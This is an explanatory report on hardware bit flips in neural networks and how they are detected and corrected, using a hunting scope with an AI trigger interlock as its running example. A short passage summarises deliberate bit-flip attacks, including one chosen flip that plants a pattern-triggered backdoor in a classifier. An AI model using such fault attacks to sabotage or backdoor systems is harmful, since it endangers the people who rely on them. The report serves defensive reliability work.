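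A protective measure can remove errors and still raise the share of the remaining ones that are harmful. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues switched on a GPU's error-correcting memory, the share of output errors that changed what one object detector reported rose from 8 to 61 percent, because the memory had mostly removed errors that would have done no harm.

The best-known example from the Iowa study is a man labelled as a mushroom. According to the study's detailed results, the network had already labelled him a chimpanzee before the flip changed the label to "mushroom". Both errors are dangerous for a self-driving car, but the chimpanzee label is arguably worse for a hunter, who might shoot at an animal.

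In other examples, flips changed a correct label to a wrong one, from "train" to "clock" or "girl", and from "tank" to "keyboard" or "trout". The same network also made strange errors on hardware without faults, where it labelled babies as a bed, a television and a snail. But most of its errors there confused similar things, such as a baby and a girl.

The huge activations described earlier would produce such distant labels. In one ImageNet network, ten flips changed the label of a police van, and six of them changed it to "tench", a freshwater fish. These networks ran in TensorFlow, which normally uses 32-bit floating point. The example scope's 8-bit activations cannot grow that large, so its share of dangerous changes could be quite different.

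Its definition of danger also differs. By the Iowa rule, labelling a deer as a person is a dangerous error, because a car should react differently to each. In the scope, that error normally makes the hunter pass up a shot. The same team later repeated the comparison with other groupings, such as one that put all road vehicles together, and faults still produced a larger share of dangerous errors (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024, *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*). The result therefore depends less on one choice of groups, but this isn't an independent replication, and a hunter wouldn't use any of the groupings.

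### Damage that an average hides

Many sights and cameras use an object detector, which finds several objects in one picture and draws a box around each. The usual score is average precision, which combines the share of objects the network finds across all test pictures with the share of its detections that are correct.

Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, found that average precision can barely change even when a fault does serious damage. They flipped single bits in three detectors, using 1,000 pictures from each dataset. When they flipped activation bits in one detector, Faster R-CNN, as it processed street scenes, average precision changed by less than 0.1 percent. But in 0.7 percent of the pictures, one flip removed more than 30 percent of the correct detections.

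Both figures can be true because the score pools all objects. If 7 pictures in 1,000 lose a third of their objects, and all pictures contain about the same number, the whole test set loses only about 0.2 percent of its objects. But a person in one of those seven pictures may no longer be detected, which is the dangerous kind of error for a device like the FN launcher.

Average precision can also exaggerate the damage. In another detector, YOLOv3, flipped weight bits lowered it from 89.4 to 34.4 percent on street scenes, although they changed the detections in only about 3 percent of the pictures. In those pictures, the detector reported dozens of objects that didn't exist, with confidence scores close to 100 percent. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, so the false ones went to the top of the list and lowered the score for the whole test set.

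Qutub and colleagues instead propose measuring the share of pictures in which a flip silently changes the number of missed or false objects. By this measure, a single flip corrupted between 0.4 and 4.2 percent of pictures, depending on the detector, the dataset and whether the flip hit a weight or an activation. Flips in weights were about twice as likely to corrupt a picture as flips in activations.

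In a test of permanent faults on a 126-frame street video, about 3 percent of stuck weight bits created "ghost" objects that appeared in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame often discards a false detection that appears in only one frame, but it may accept a ghost that stays in view.

*Silent Blindness* (2026) reports the same problem in small hardware classifiers that detect malicious software. In simulations, about 70 percent of faults in two common types changed the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Some of these faults could still change how an individual program is classified.

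Overall accuracy before and after a fault is therefore too coarse a measure for the example scope. A better test would count the pictures of people that lose the label "person" and those in which the score falls below the threshold.

### Every bit of a small 8-bit network

Engineers often regard 8-bit networks as resistant to bit flips. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, tested this belief on the whole model file, which also contains program code, settings and names. Their network recognized handwritten digits, and its 5.8-kilobyte file was small enough that they could flip each of its roughly 47,000 bits in turn and run every damaged copy on a real AI accelerator from AMD. The device froze so often that they built a separate computer to restart it.

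They then did the same with a version of the network for ordinary processors, in a format of the PyTorch software.

| Effect of the flip | AMD accelerator | PyTorch format |
|---|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Small loss of accuracy | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Program stopped | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Device froze | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Severe loss of accuracy | 4.5% | 0.1% |

Gongye and Fei call the last three rows single points of failure. These rows make up about a fifth of the bits on the accelerator and two fifths in the PyTorch format. Most flips in these bits stop the program or freeze the device, which a hunter would probably notice. Flips that reduce accuracy while everything seems to work are more dangerous, and they were about 45 times as common on the accelerator as in the PyTorch format.

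Only 0.33 percent of the bits in the part of the accelerator's file that stores weights and biases were single points of failure, compared with 22 to 35 percent in the parts that contain program code. The accelerator's code also includes the scale factors, which convert results back to 8 bits. In ResNet-18, a much larger network, flipping one bit in a scale factor reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in more than half of the layers tested.

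The belief that 8-bit networks are robust therefore mostly holds for the weights but not for the rest of the file. Many fault-injection campaigns flip bits only in the weights, and such a campaign would have missed nearly all the serious failures here. The one-in-five figure probably doesn't apply to the example scope, because weights and biases made up only a tenth of this tiny file. The scope has 3 megabytes of weights and probably much less code, so a random flip in its memory would usually hit a weight.

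### Faults that corrupt many numbers

Most of the injection studies above flip one bit at a time. That is a reasonable model for many particle strikes in memory, but a fault in the chip's logic can corrupt whole groups of results. Tung, Huang and colleagues, a team mostly from the chipmaker NVIDIA, simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 600 million corrupted values.

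Just over half of these values were zero, often because a fault in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. Only 1 percent were infinity or NaN, so a check for these would have missed nearly all of the values. The remaining 48 percent were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and fewer than 40 percent of those differed from the correct number by a single bit.

A fault that sets a classifier's scores to zero can be dangerous. In the first worked example, the scores were 3.0 for "person", 2.0 for "game animal" and 0.5 for "other". If a fault changes the "person" score to zero, softmax gives 74 percent for "game animal", and Version B frees the trigger. If all three scores become zero, each class gets 33 percent, the display goes blank, and the trigger is also free.

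Beam tests had already suggested that single-bit flips are too simple a model of GPU faults. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32, and one fault in a shared circuit can corrupt all 32 results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the YOLOv3 detector in a beam and compared the results with those from several kinds of injected fault. They measured the share of errors that were critical, meaning that they changed what the detector reported. Injecting a mixture of single-bit flips, random values and corrupted groups of 32 gave a share close to that in the beam. With single-bit flips alone, the share was 3.5 times lower for 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times lower for 32-bit numbers.

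Tests that flip single bits at random can also overstate the danger. In floating-point numbers, most of the harm comes from flips in the exponent bits, and a random flip in a 32-bit number hits one of the 8 exponent bits a quarter of the time. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, the exponent bits were the least likely to flip.

This weakens one assumption in the Iowa study. Laskar and colleagues injected only single flips, citing earlier work in which single and multiple flips had similar effects on programs. That assumption no longer looks safe for faults in GPU logic. Their figures still describe the effect of flipping one bit of an activation, but they could be too low or too high for the mixture of faults in a real chip. Gongye and Fei's results are less affected because they concern bits stored in a file, where single flips do occur.

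The GPU results also have limits. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults, not soft errors, and the GPU's memory had error correction, so simple bit flips in memory contributed little to the results. A scope's chip is also far simpler than a data-centre GPU. To test it, its maker would need to inject zeros and corrupted groups of numbers as well as single flips, in proportions measured on that chip. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested, because any update to the weights can change how a network responds to faults, as Ruospo and colleagues point out.

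### Random flips and deliberate ones

Most of the tests so far flipped bits at random. Gongye and Fei were concerned with deliberate attacks, but they mainly tested every bit of a small file in turn. An attacker can choose which bit to flip, and a well-chosen flip does far more damage than a random one. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one or two chosen flips cut a modern object detector's performance by more than 77 percent. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a directed search for harmful faults in the network of a commercial driver-assistance system. The search found about 30 times as many faults that led to hazards as the best competing method.

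Researchers at George Mason University showed in 2025 that flipping one chosen bit can make a classifier misread any picture that contains a particular pattern, while it works normally on all others. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change. The attacker must know the classifier's exact weights and be able to run code on the same machine, so a scope that never connects to anything is harder to attack than a shared server.

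A random campaign therefore can't put a limit on what an attacker could do. Suppose 24 of the example scope's 24 million weight bits would be disastrous if they flipped. A campaign of 10,000 random flips has only about a 1 percent chance of hitting any of them, but an attacker who knows where they are needs to flip only one. A campaign that finds no disastrous flips is still informative about accidents, because a random particle would be just as unlikely to hit those bits.

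## How are corrupted memory and faulty arithmetic detected?

Devices use redundancy to detect most hardware errors, but it doesn't detect model errors. A device stores extra bits that must agree with the data, or does a calculation twice and compares the results.

### Parity and error-correcting code

The simplest check is a parity bit, one extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The weight 0.15 from the earlier example, stored as 15 (00001111 in binary), has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If the sign bit flips, the count becomes odd and the chip detects an error, but it can't identify which bit flipped. If two bits of the same weight flip, the count stays even and the chip detects no error.

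Error-correcting code (ECC) uses several parity bits, called check bits, each covering a different selection of positions, so that together they show where an error is. Protecting one 8-bit weight takes 12 positions, numbered from 1. Check bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the weight fills the rest in order, from its lowest bit in position 3 to its sign bit in position 12. The check bits that cover a position are those whose numbers add up to it, so check bits 8 and 4 cover the sign bit. If the sign bit flips, only those two checks fail, and the chip adds 8 and 4 to find that it must flip position 12 back.

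A thirteenth bit stores the parity of all the others, so that the chip can detect a double error. If positions 12 and 11 both flip, checks 1, 2 and 4 fail, which points to position 7, although that bit is correct. But the overall parity is still even, which rules out a single flip, so the chip reports an error without changing any bits. This scheme is called SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection.

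Three flips can look like one. If position 3 also flips, only check 4 fails and the overall parity is odd, exactly as if check bit 4 alone had flipped. The chip changes that check bit, leaves the data wrong and reports a successful repair, so the network calculates with −50 instead of 15.

Eight data bits need five check bits, but longer words need proportionally fewer. A standard code adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, or 12.5 percent, as Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues note in *BARE-AI* (2026). In the example scope, eight weights would share a word, and the check bits would take up 375 kilobytes. One parity bit per weight would take up the same space but could not correct any errors. With the longer word, however, the chip can correct only one flipped bit among eight weights. Correcting each additional flip takes about seven more check bits per word.

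Chip designers therefore try to prevent more than one bit from flipping in the same word. They place the bits of each word far apart, so a particle that hits neighbouring cells flips only one bit in each of several words. The device can also scrub its memory, which means reading through it regularly and correcting single flips before a second bit in the same word flips.

Some methods act on a double error instead of just reporting it. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, set the damaged weight to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so zero is usually a better guess than a corrupted value. In the worked example from the second section, the flip from 0.15 to −1.13 changed "person" to "game animal". With a weight of zero, the display would still show "person", at 57 percent instead of 62.

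Raji and colleagues simulated this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. When each bit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, accuracy was 10 percent without protection (no better than guessing), 66 percent with ECC alone, and 99 percent with both ECC and zeroing. At 1 in 100, too many weights had three or more flips, and accuracy fell to 14 percent even with zeroing. The protection enlarged the circuit by 47.5 percent, nearly all of it for the ECC, because each 16-bit weight had its own check bits. Raji and colleagues also report a gain of more than 300 percent at a flip rate of 1 in 10, but this assumes that no weight has more than two flips, and accuracy at that rate is still only 31 percent.

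Other codes need no extra memory because they put the check bits inside the weights. The lowest bit of a weight in the example scope is worth only 0.01, so a designer could use it as a parity bit with little effect on the labels. *SANAI*, a recent code of this kind, requires no retraining. It puts the check bits in different layers from the weights they protect, whereas earlier codes keep them next to those weights, where the same damage can reach both. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) instead adjusts a trained network so that its weights and intermediate results satisfy certain linear equations. If an equation stops holding, either the memory or the arithmetic has an error. Correcting the error requires solving an optimisation problem, and the paper leaves a faster version to future work.

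Ordinary ECC protects a number only while it is in memory. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that airliners usually have ECC memory but that it doesn't cover bit flips in the processor's cache and registers. ECC also can't catch a number that the chip miscalculated before storing it, because the check bits then match the wrong number.

### Checksums of the stored weights

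A checksum is a short number computed from a whole block of data. The device stores the correct value, recomputes it from time to time and compares the two. In the worked example, the four weights in front of the last layer are stored as the integers 15, 34, 50 and 20, which add up to 119. If the sign bit of the first weight flips, the sum becomes −9, which no longer matches the stored 119.

A plain sum misses errors that cancel out. If one flip raises 15 to 31 and another lowers 50 to 34, the sum doesn't change. So engineers usually use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the block as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number in a special kind of arithmetic and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases and takes up four bytes, however long the block is.

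A checksum detects corruption but can't repair it. When a block fails its check, the device can reload it from a clean copy in permanent storage. If the reloaded block also fails, the memory cell probably has a permanent fault, or the supply voltage is too low.

Checksums detect corruption later than ECC, which checks a weight every time the chip reads it. If the example scope checked a thirtieth of its weights, or 100 kilobytes, after every image, checking them all would take one second, and a corrupted weight could affect about 30 images before the check found it. The checksums should also cover the program code, settings and scale factors, because Gongye and Fei found most of the dangerous bits there rather than in the weights.

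### Running the network twice, or three times

A device can run the network twice on the same image and compare the outputs. A soft error in a register is very unlikely to affect both runs in the same way, so the outputs differ, and a third run can show which one was right. This needs no extra hardware, but it doubles the time and energy for each image. It also misses corrupted weights and damaged multipliers, which give the same wrong answer both times.

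Lockstep processors run the same instructions on two cores, and a comparison circuit checks that their outputs match. One core often runs a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance hits them at different points in the program. Lockstep detects both soft errors and permanent faults in one core, but it doesn't show which core is right. If both cores read the same wrong weight from memory, their outputs still match, so lockstep also needs ECC memory. In a battery-powered device, duplicating an AI accelerator with hundreds of multipliers is much less practical than duplicating a small control processor.

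Triple modular redundancy adds a third channel and a vote, so the device can continue with the majority answer. Daniels calls this kind of redundancy the main protection against bit flips in aircraft electronics. Triple redundancy requires three times the hardware or computing, plus a voting circuit, which can also fail.

Software can protect a few important numbers by storing extra copies of them. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software restored it from the others and recorded the event. The inverted copy also lets the software detect a fault that overwrites all three with zeros, which it would miss with three ordinary copies because they would still agree. Daniels suspects that a lack of such copies contributed to the A320 upset of October 2025, though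 the investigation was still open when he wrote.

### Why two copies on one chip can fail together

Two copies of a model on the same chip share a battery, voltage regulator, clock and temperature, and often the memory that stores the weights. When the battery runs low, both copies may start to miscalculate at the same time. If both read a weight from the same faulty memory cell, they get the same wrong number, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. Storing a separate set of weights for each copy in a different part of the memory solves the problem of the shared faulty cell, but not the problem of low voltage.

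Even a small share of failures with a common cause can account for most undetected failures. Suppose each copy fails at a rate of 100 FIT, or once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, the chance that both copies fail in the same hour would be 1 in 100 trillion. If 5 percent of the failures instead hit both copies and produce the same wrong label, undetected failures occur at a rate of 5 FIT, or once in 200 million hours. That is about 500,000 times as often as if all failures were independent.

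A third copy on the same chip would not help much, because the shared causes of failure affect it too. Checking for those causes separately is more useful, for instance with a circuit that monitors the supply voltage or a watchdog timer that resets the processor if the program stops responding. Two chips with separate power supplies share fewer causes of failure.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

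Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a much cheaper way to check it than doing it again. The method dates from 1984 and is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Let the first matrix here contain weights and the second activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the weight matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these two sums by the activations gives the column sums that the product must have:

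$$4\times5+6\times7=62 \qquad 4\times6+6\times8=72$$

The actual column sums agree, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If the bit worth 16 flips in the result 43, it becomes 59, and the first column adds up to 78, which is 16 too many.

A further sum, with the first row counted once, the second row twice, and so on, can locate the error, as Gao, Hua and Chen explain in *V-ABFT* (2026). For the first column, this sum should be 19 + 2 × 43 = 105, but the error makes it 137, a difference of 32. Dividing 32 by the difference of 16 in the plain sum gives 2, so the error is in the second row. The chip subtracts 16 from 59 to get the correct value, 43, without repeating the multiplication. This works only if the column contains a single error.

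The check can also cover the stored weights, but only if the device keeps column sums computed before the fault. Suppose a bit flip changes a weight from 3 to 7, so that the first column of the product adds up to 82. With the original column sums of 4 and 6, the expected total is 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, and the device detects the error. If the device computes the column sums after the flip, it gets 8 and 6. The expected total is then 8 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 82, which matches the faulty product, so the check misses the error.

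The check adds proportionally less computation to layers with more outputs. It adds one row to the weight matrix, so a layer with 256 outputs needs 1/256, or 0.4 percent, more multiplications, plus some additions. The example scope's last layer has only three outputs, so it needs a third more multiplications. The real overhead is higher than the increase in multiplications, because the chip also has to move data and do the comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 12 percent on Ascend AI processors.

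### The tolerance in floating point

In integer arithmetic, the two sums must match exactly. In floating point, they can differ even when the hardware works correctly, because the chip rounds after each step and the two calculations add the numbers in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

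The check therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than the tolerance. The classical formula multiplies the number of products in each sum by the relative rounding error of the number format, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, so the formula is not valid for bfloat16.

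Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance from measurements instead. He ran 20,000 error-free bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU, recorded about 80 million differences between the sums, and chose a tolerance that should cause about one false alarm in a million multiplications on sound hardware. He then flipped bits in the results.

| Flipped bits in a bfloat16 result | Detected |
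|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the upper significand bits | 10 of 200 |
| One, two or four of the lowest significand bits | 0 of 600 |

Khosla set a target of 90 percent for exponent bits before collecting data, but the check reached 76 percent. He also found that his analysis had missed some of the largest errors because it did not account for NaN in the comparison with the limit.

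Many chips add up the products in 32 bits and then round the result to 16 bits. Checking before that rounding makes the tolerance about 1,000 times finer, according to Gao and colleagues. In their tests, their method, which estimates the tolerance from the spread of the numbers in each matrix, detected every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 and raised no false alarms. Khosla counted all eight exponent bits and checked after the rounding, so the two detection rates aren't directly comparable.

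Checksums have done worse on genuinely faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports a test on data-centre machines known to produce silent errors. Khosla counts 15 machines, and the checksums failed to detect the errors on 14. The errors may have been rare and too small to exceed the checksums' tolerance, or they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Running the checks may also have made the errors rarer, because the faults depended on how heavily the chip was loaded.

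The example scope's 8-bit integers remove the tolerance problem, provided the chip compares the sums before scaling the results back to 8 bits. The check still misses errors outside the multiplication, such as those in preprocessing, pooling or softmax. A control fault could also go undetected if it stopped both the multiplication and its check, because two results of zero would match.

### SAVE: strong protection for selected bits

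Zheng and colleagues combined several of these methods in SAVE, the system that divides bits into the robust, ranging and vulnerable groups described earlier. It assumes a GPU with a few megabytes of memory in which bits never flip and a large ordinary memory in which they do. Running everything through the small reliable memory would make the network more than 1,000 times slower, so SAVE can use it only selectively.

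This choice begins with the selection stage, which runs once, before the device is in use. SAVE calculates the range of every layer's results from the possible pixel values and sorts the bits into the three groups. This takes less than ten seconds for each network tested.

In the allocation stage, SAVE divides each activation matrix into four blocks and gives the blocks with the most vulnerable bits priority for the reliable memory. The weights always stay in ordinary memory because the main processor has a clean copy. For one vision transformer, only 17 percent of its working memory had to be reliable.

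The verification stage runs alongside the network. While the GPU computes the next layer, the main processor compares the weights from the layer just finished with the clean copy. For activations in ordinary memory, SAVE compares the ranging bits with their limits. To check the vulnerable bits, the main processor repeats the multiplications with short integers, which is much faster than repeating them in full precision. If a check finds a mismatch, the edit stage restarts the network from the layer with the error.

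In simulations, three consecutive flipped bits reduced the accuracy of unprotected networks to below 5 percent. Networks protected by SAVE kept their accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits and ran less than 9 percent slower on average. SAVE increased the main processor's workload by 20 percent. Networks that used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers slowed by 10 to 15 percent, because shorter numbers have fewer robust bits to skip.

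These results depend on Zheng and colleagues' assumption that the main processor's memory, the GPU's registers and caches, and 6 megabytes of GPU memory are reliable. Their simulation flipped no bits there. But Daniels says ECC memory leaves caches and registers exposed, and Jonckers and colleagues found that flips in accumulator registers changed labels especially often. SAVE protects against flips in the GPU's main memory, but not against faulty arithmetic in general.

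The comparison is also harsh on ECC, because Zheng and colleagues count accuracy as zero once two bit flips in a word stop the program. Stopping is bad for a satellite that has to keep working, but in a scope it may be much safer than a wrong label.

The complicated part of SAVE would add little to the example scope. The scope's 3 megabytes of weights would fit in a 6-megabyte reliable memory, probably along with the activations, and if both fit, SAVE itself has almost no overhead. A designer could get most of the same benefit by putting ECC on the whole memory.

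### Monitors and partitioning

The BARE-AI system adds counters to the chip to record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations equal to zero. A small classifier compares these statistics with values from fault-free runs. Rahaman and colleagues designed BARE-AI to detect deliberate attacks, but they also tested it with random bit flips. It detected a single flipped bit in 91.3 percent of cases, with 4.2 percent false alarms.

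If that false-alarm rate applied to each image separately, a scope that processes 30 images per second would raise more than one false alarm every second. Since real faults are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. An alarm could still be a useful reason to run the weight checksum immediately.

The reported overhead is low, at under 3 percent more energy, under 4 percent more chip area and about 10 percent more time. But these figures are for a network designed to fit on the chip, which is much smaller than the large set of classifiers run in software to get the detection rates. Rahaman and colleagues don't show that the smaller network matches those rates.

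Reliability-aware partitioning tries to limit the damage from errors without detecting them. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's layers between two different accelerators. The method first injects faults into one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers, then searches for a division that balances speed, energy use and accuracy under faults. When each number had a 10 percent chance of a flipped bit, the method raised average accuracy from 47.5 to 57.3 percent, while increasing running time by about 2 percent and energy use by about 3 percent.

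At a 1 percent chance, which is still far above anything cosmic rays cause, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Debnath and colleagues also use a fault model that doesn't depend on the accelerator, so it is unclear why faults would damage a layer less on one accelerator than on the other. The example scope has only one accelerator anyway. Testing individual layers could still help its designer, because faults did much more damage in some layers than in others. In ResNet18, faults in the first layer lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, and faults in the next most sensitive layer lowered it by 16. If the scope has enough energy to repeat only part of the calculation, the first layer is a good candidate.

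### What fits the example scope

Battery life and price rule out three complete chips with a vote. Most of the other methods are affordable, at least by a rough calculation:

| Method | Extra cost in the example scope | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on 64-bit words | 375 kilobytes of memory | Registers and arithmetic |
| CRC of weights, settings and code | A few bytes per block, 100 kilobytes to read per image | Delay of up to a second |
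| Three copies of the threshold, scale factors and trigger setting | A few kilobytes | Everything else |
| Integer matrix checksums | Under 1% more multiplications in wide layers | Steps outside the multiplication |
| Second run of the network | Twice the time and energy per image | Wrong weights, permanent faults |
| Three chips with a vote | Three times the hardware and energy | Model errors, the voting circuit |

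ECC and the CRC together cover the stored weights well, and both versions of the scope could have them. The matrix checksums cover much of the arithmetic, but their actual overhead on a small chip could be well above 1 percent, and the maker would have to measure it. In Version B, the small processor that controls the interlock is the best place for lockstep, because a fault there can release the trigger even if the network's label is right.

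Version B could run the network twice only when the hunter starts to press the trigger and the label would leave the trigger unlocked, rather than on every image. At 30 images per second, the second run delays the shot by about a thirtieth of a second and uses almost no extra energy over a day's hunting.

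## Can corrupted results be recognised from their values?

Corrupted results can usually be recognised from their values in floating-point networks, because most single bit flips that change the label also produce an implausibly large number. In an 8-bit network like the example scope's, a corrupted number tends to look normal, so the device needs other clues, such as an odd pattern in the class scores or a wrong answer to a stored test picture.

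### Range supervision step by step

Range supervision checks whether a network's activations fall within limits recorded on fault-free hardware. Engineers set these limits by running the network on thousands of ordinary pictures and recording the lowest and highest activation in each layer. The lowest is normally zero in layers that end with ReLU. If any new activation falls outside the stored limits, the device can clip it to the nearest limit, set it to zero or raise an alarm.

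Suppose a floating-point version of the example scope has limits of 0 and 6.0 for the layer with the two neurons from the earlier worked example. The camera points at a person, both activations are 2.0, and the display shows "person" with 62 percent. A flip of the second-highest exponent bit then changes one activation from 2.0 to 3.7 × 10¹⁹. The check catches this, but the label after the repair depends on which neuron the flip hit:

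| Response | Flip in first neuron | Flip in second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Person, 100% | Game animal, 100% |
| Clip to 6.0 | Person, 97% | Game animal, 73% |
| Set to zero | Game animal, 59% | Person, 74% |
| Raise an alarm and recalculate | Person, 62% | Person, 62% |

Clipping the second neuron's activation to 6.0 still leaves it at three times the correct value, and this neuron mostly raises the score for "game animal". Setting the first neuron's activation to zero removes most of the score for "person".

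Some bit flips do not trigger the check. If the sign bit of the first neuron's other weight flips, 0.34 becomes −0.34 and the sum becomes 0.15 × 2.0 − 0.34 × 5.0 = −1.4. ReLU turns this into zero, which is a normal activation. Every value in the layer stays within its limits, and the display shows "game animal" with 59 percent.

### Ranger, the early version

In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) presented Ranger, a tool that adds clipping to a trained network without retraining it. They set the clipping limits using a fifth of the training pictures, which took about an hour for their largest network.

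Ranger also checks some of the steps between layers. Suppose one layer has an upper limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000, with a pooling step between them. A fault in the pooling step changes a 2 to 1,026. If the device checks only the two layers, the error reaches the second one, which clips it to 1,000. But pooling only selects or averages existing values, so its correct output cannot exceed 10. Ranger therefore applies the limit of 10 to the pooling step too, and the next layer receives 10 instead of 1,026.

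In tests on six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the label from 14.92 to 0.44 percent, while adding about 0.5 percent more computation. It also worked when several bits flipped at once. It did less well on two networks that steer a car, where the share of faults that caused a large steering error fell from 23.76 to 2.49 percent. A steering angle has to be nearly exact, whereas a classifier only has to rank the right class first.

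Chen and colleagues tested each network on ten pictures and injected no faults into the last layer. That layer outputs the class scores, and clipping them did not help. The researchers suggest calculating this small layer twice instead.

Limits taken from training pictures can also be too narrow for new ones. In one classifier running on fault-free hardware, 5 of 50,000 new pictures produced activations above the limits. Clipping these activations to the limits left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but setting them to zero gave three of the five pictures wrong labels.

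Designers can also build the limits into the network by replacing ReLU with a function that never exceeds a fixed value, such as the sigmoid. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that the average error rate after a flip of the highest exponent bit was about 51 percent with ReLU and about 20 percent with two sigmoid-type functions. However, such functions can't correct a value that changes after they output it.

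### A safety case for traffic cameras

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues at Intel and the University of British Columbia then used range supervision as a detector in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They flipped single bits in three classifiers, including ResNet-50, and counted an alarm whenever at least one activation left its limits. This caught about 99 to 100 percent of the flips that silently changed the label. The label was wrong in 82 to 100 percent of the alarms and still right in the rest.

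The detection rate is high because of how floating point stores small numbers. Nearly all weights are close to zero, so their highest exponent bit is 0 and the next few are 1. Flipping the highest bit makes the weight enormous, while flipping one of the next few makes it smaller. More than 99 percent of the weight flips that changed a label were in the highest exponent bit.

The team also compared ways to repair the values. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of wrong labels more than 38-fold, and it worked much better than clipping when the flipped bit was in a weight. One corrupted weight affects a whole grid of activations, and clipping probably leaves many of them at their maximum. Another method, which uses the size of the number to estimate which bit flipped, did about as well as zeroing.

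These results became evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has three goals: the system detects critical soft errors, it repairs them, and the errors that remain are no more harmful on average than before. The formula behind it adds up the risk from each type of fault $i$:

$$\text{Risk}=\sum_i P_{\text{failure},i}\,\big[(1-P_{\text{detection},i})+(1-P_{\text{mitigation},i})\big]\cdot \text{Severity}_i$$

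If the device detects 99 percent of faults and repairs 98 percent of those, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so about 3 percent of faults can still do harm. The sum is a good approximation only when both percentages are high.

To estimate severity, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera pictures with 11 classes, which they sorted into vulnerable road users, vehicles and background. They counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. Flips in weights most often produced the label "car", while flips in activations most often produced "background".

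The most common dangerous error from weight flips was "pedestrian" to "car", which made up about a fifth of the total. Zeroing prevented more than 99 percent of these errors. It also prevented more than 91 percent of the most common dangerous errors from activation flips, such as "pedestrian" to "background". The dangerous share of the remaining errors did not rise. In the GPU test described earlier, that share rose because error-correcting memory mostly removed harmless errors.

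The safety case depends on conditions that the example scope doesn't meet. Geissler and colleagues assume numbers with eight exponent bits, but the scope's 8-bit integers have none. They also assume that a fallback system or a second calculation can take over when the result is infinity or NaN.

Two years later, much of the same team extended the method to errors that shift many activations slightly. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) sum each filter's activations in a layer and examine the spread of these sums. A memory fault typically raises the highest sums sharply, while noise, blur or low contrast shifts many sums slightly, which a check of the maximum alone would miss. A small decision tree then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal.

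This monitor found at least 98 percent of the silent errors, and at least 96 percent of its alarms were correct, though about two thirds of the test data was faulty. Reduced versions that watched only two or three layers did nearly as well. They slowed object detectors by 0.3 to 1.6 percent, ResNet-50 by 10.7 percent and the shallower AlexNet by 53.8 percent. A reduced monitor could therefore slow a small classifier in a scope by much more than the headline figure of 0.3 percent.

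### Why 8-bit numbers leave less room

Activations normally use a tiny part of floating point's enormous range, so a value outside that part may be an error. An 8-bit format has only 256 values, and designers choose the step between them so that activations fill the whole range. This leaves hardly any values that could reveal an error.

Suppose the scope stores activations from 0 to 6.0 as whole numbers from 0 to 255, in steps of about 0.024. It stores 2.0 as 85, or 01010101 in binary. Flipping the highest bit gives 213, which represents 5.0. If this happens to the second neuron in the worked example, the display shows "game animal" at 64 percent. The check can't catch the error, because every pattern of eight bits represents a number within the limits.

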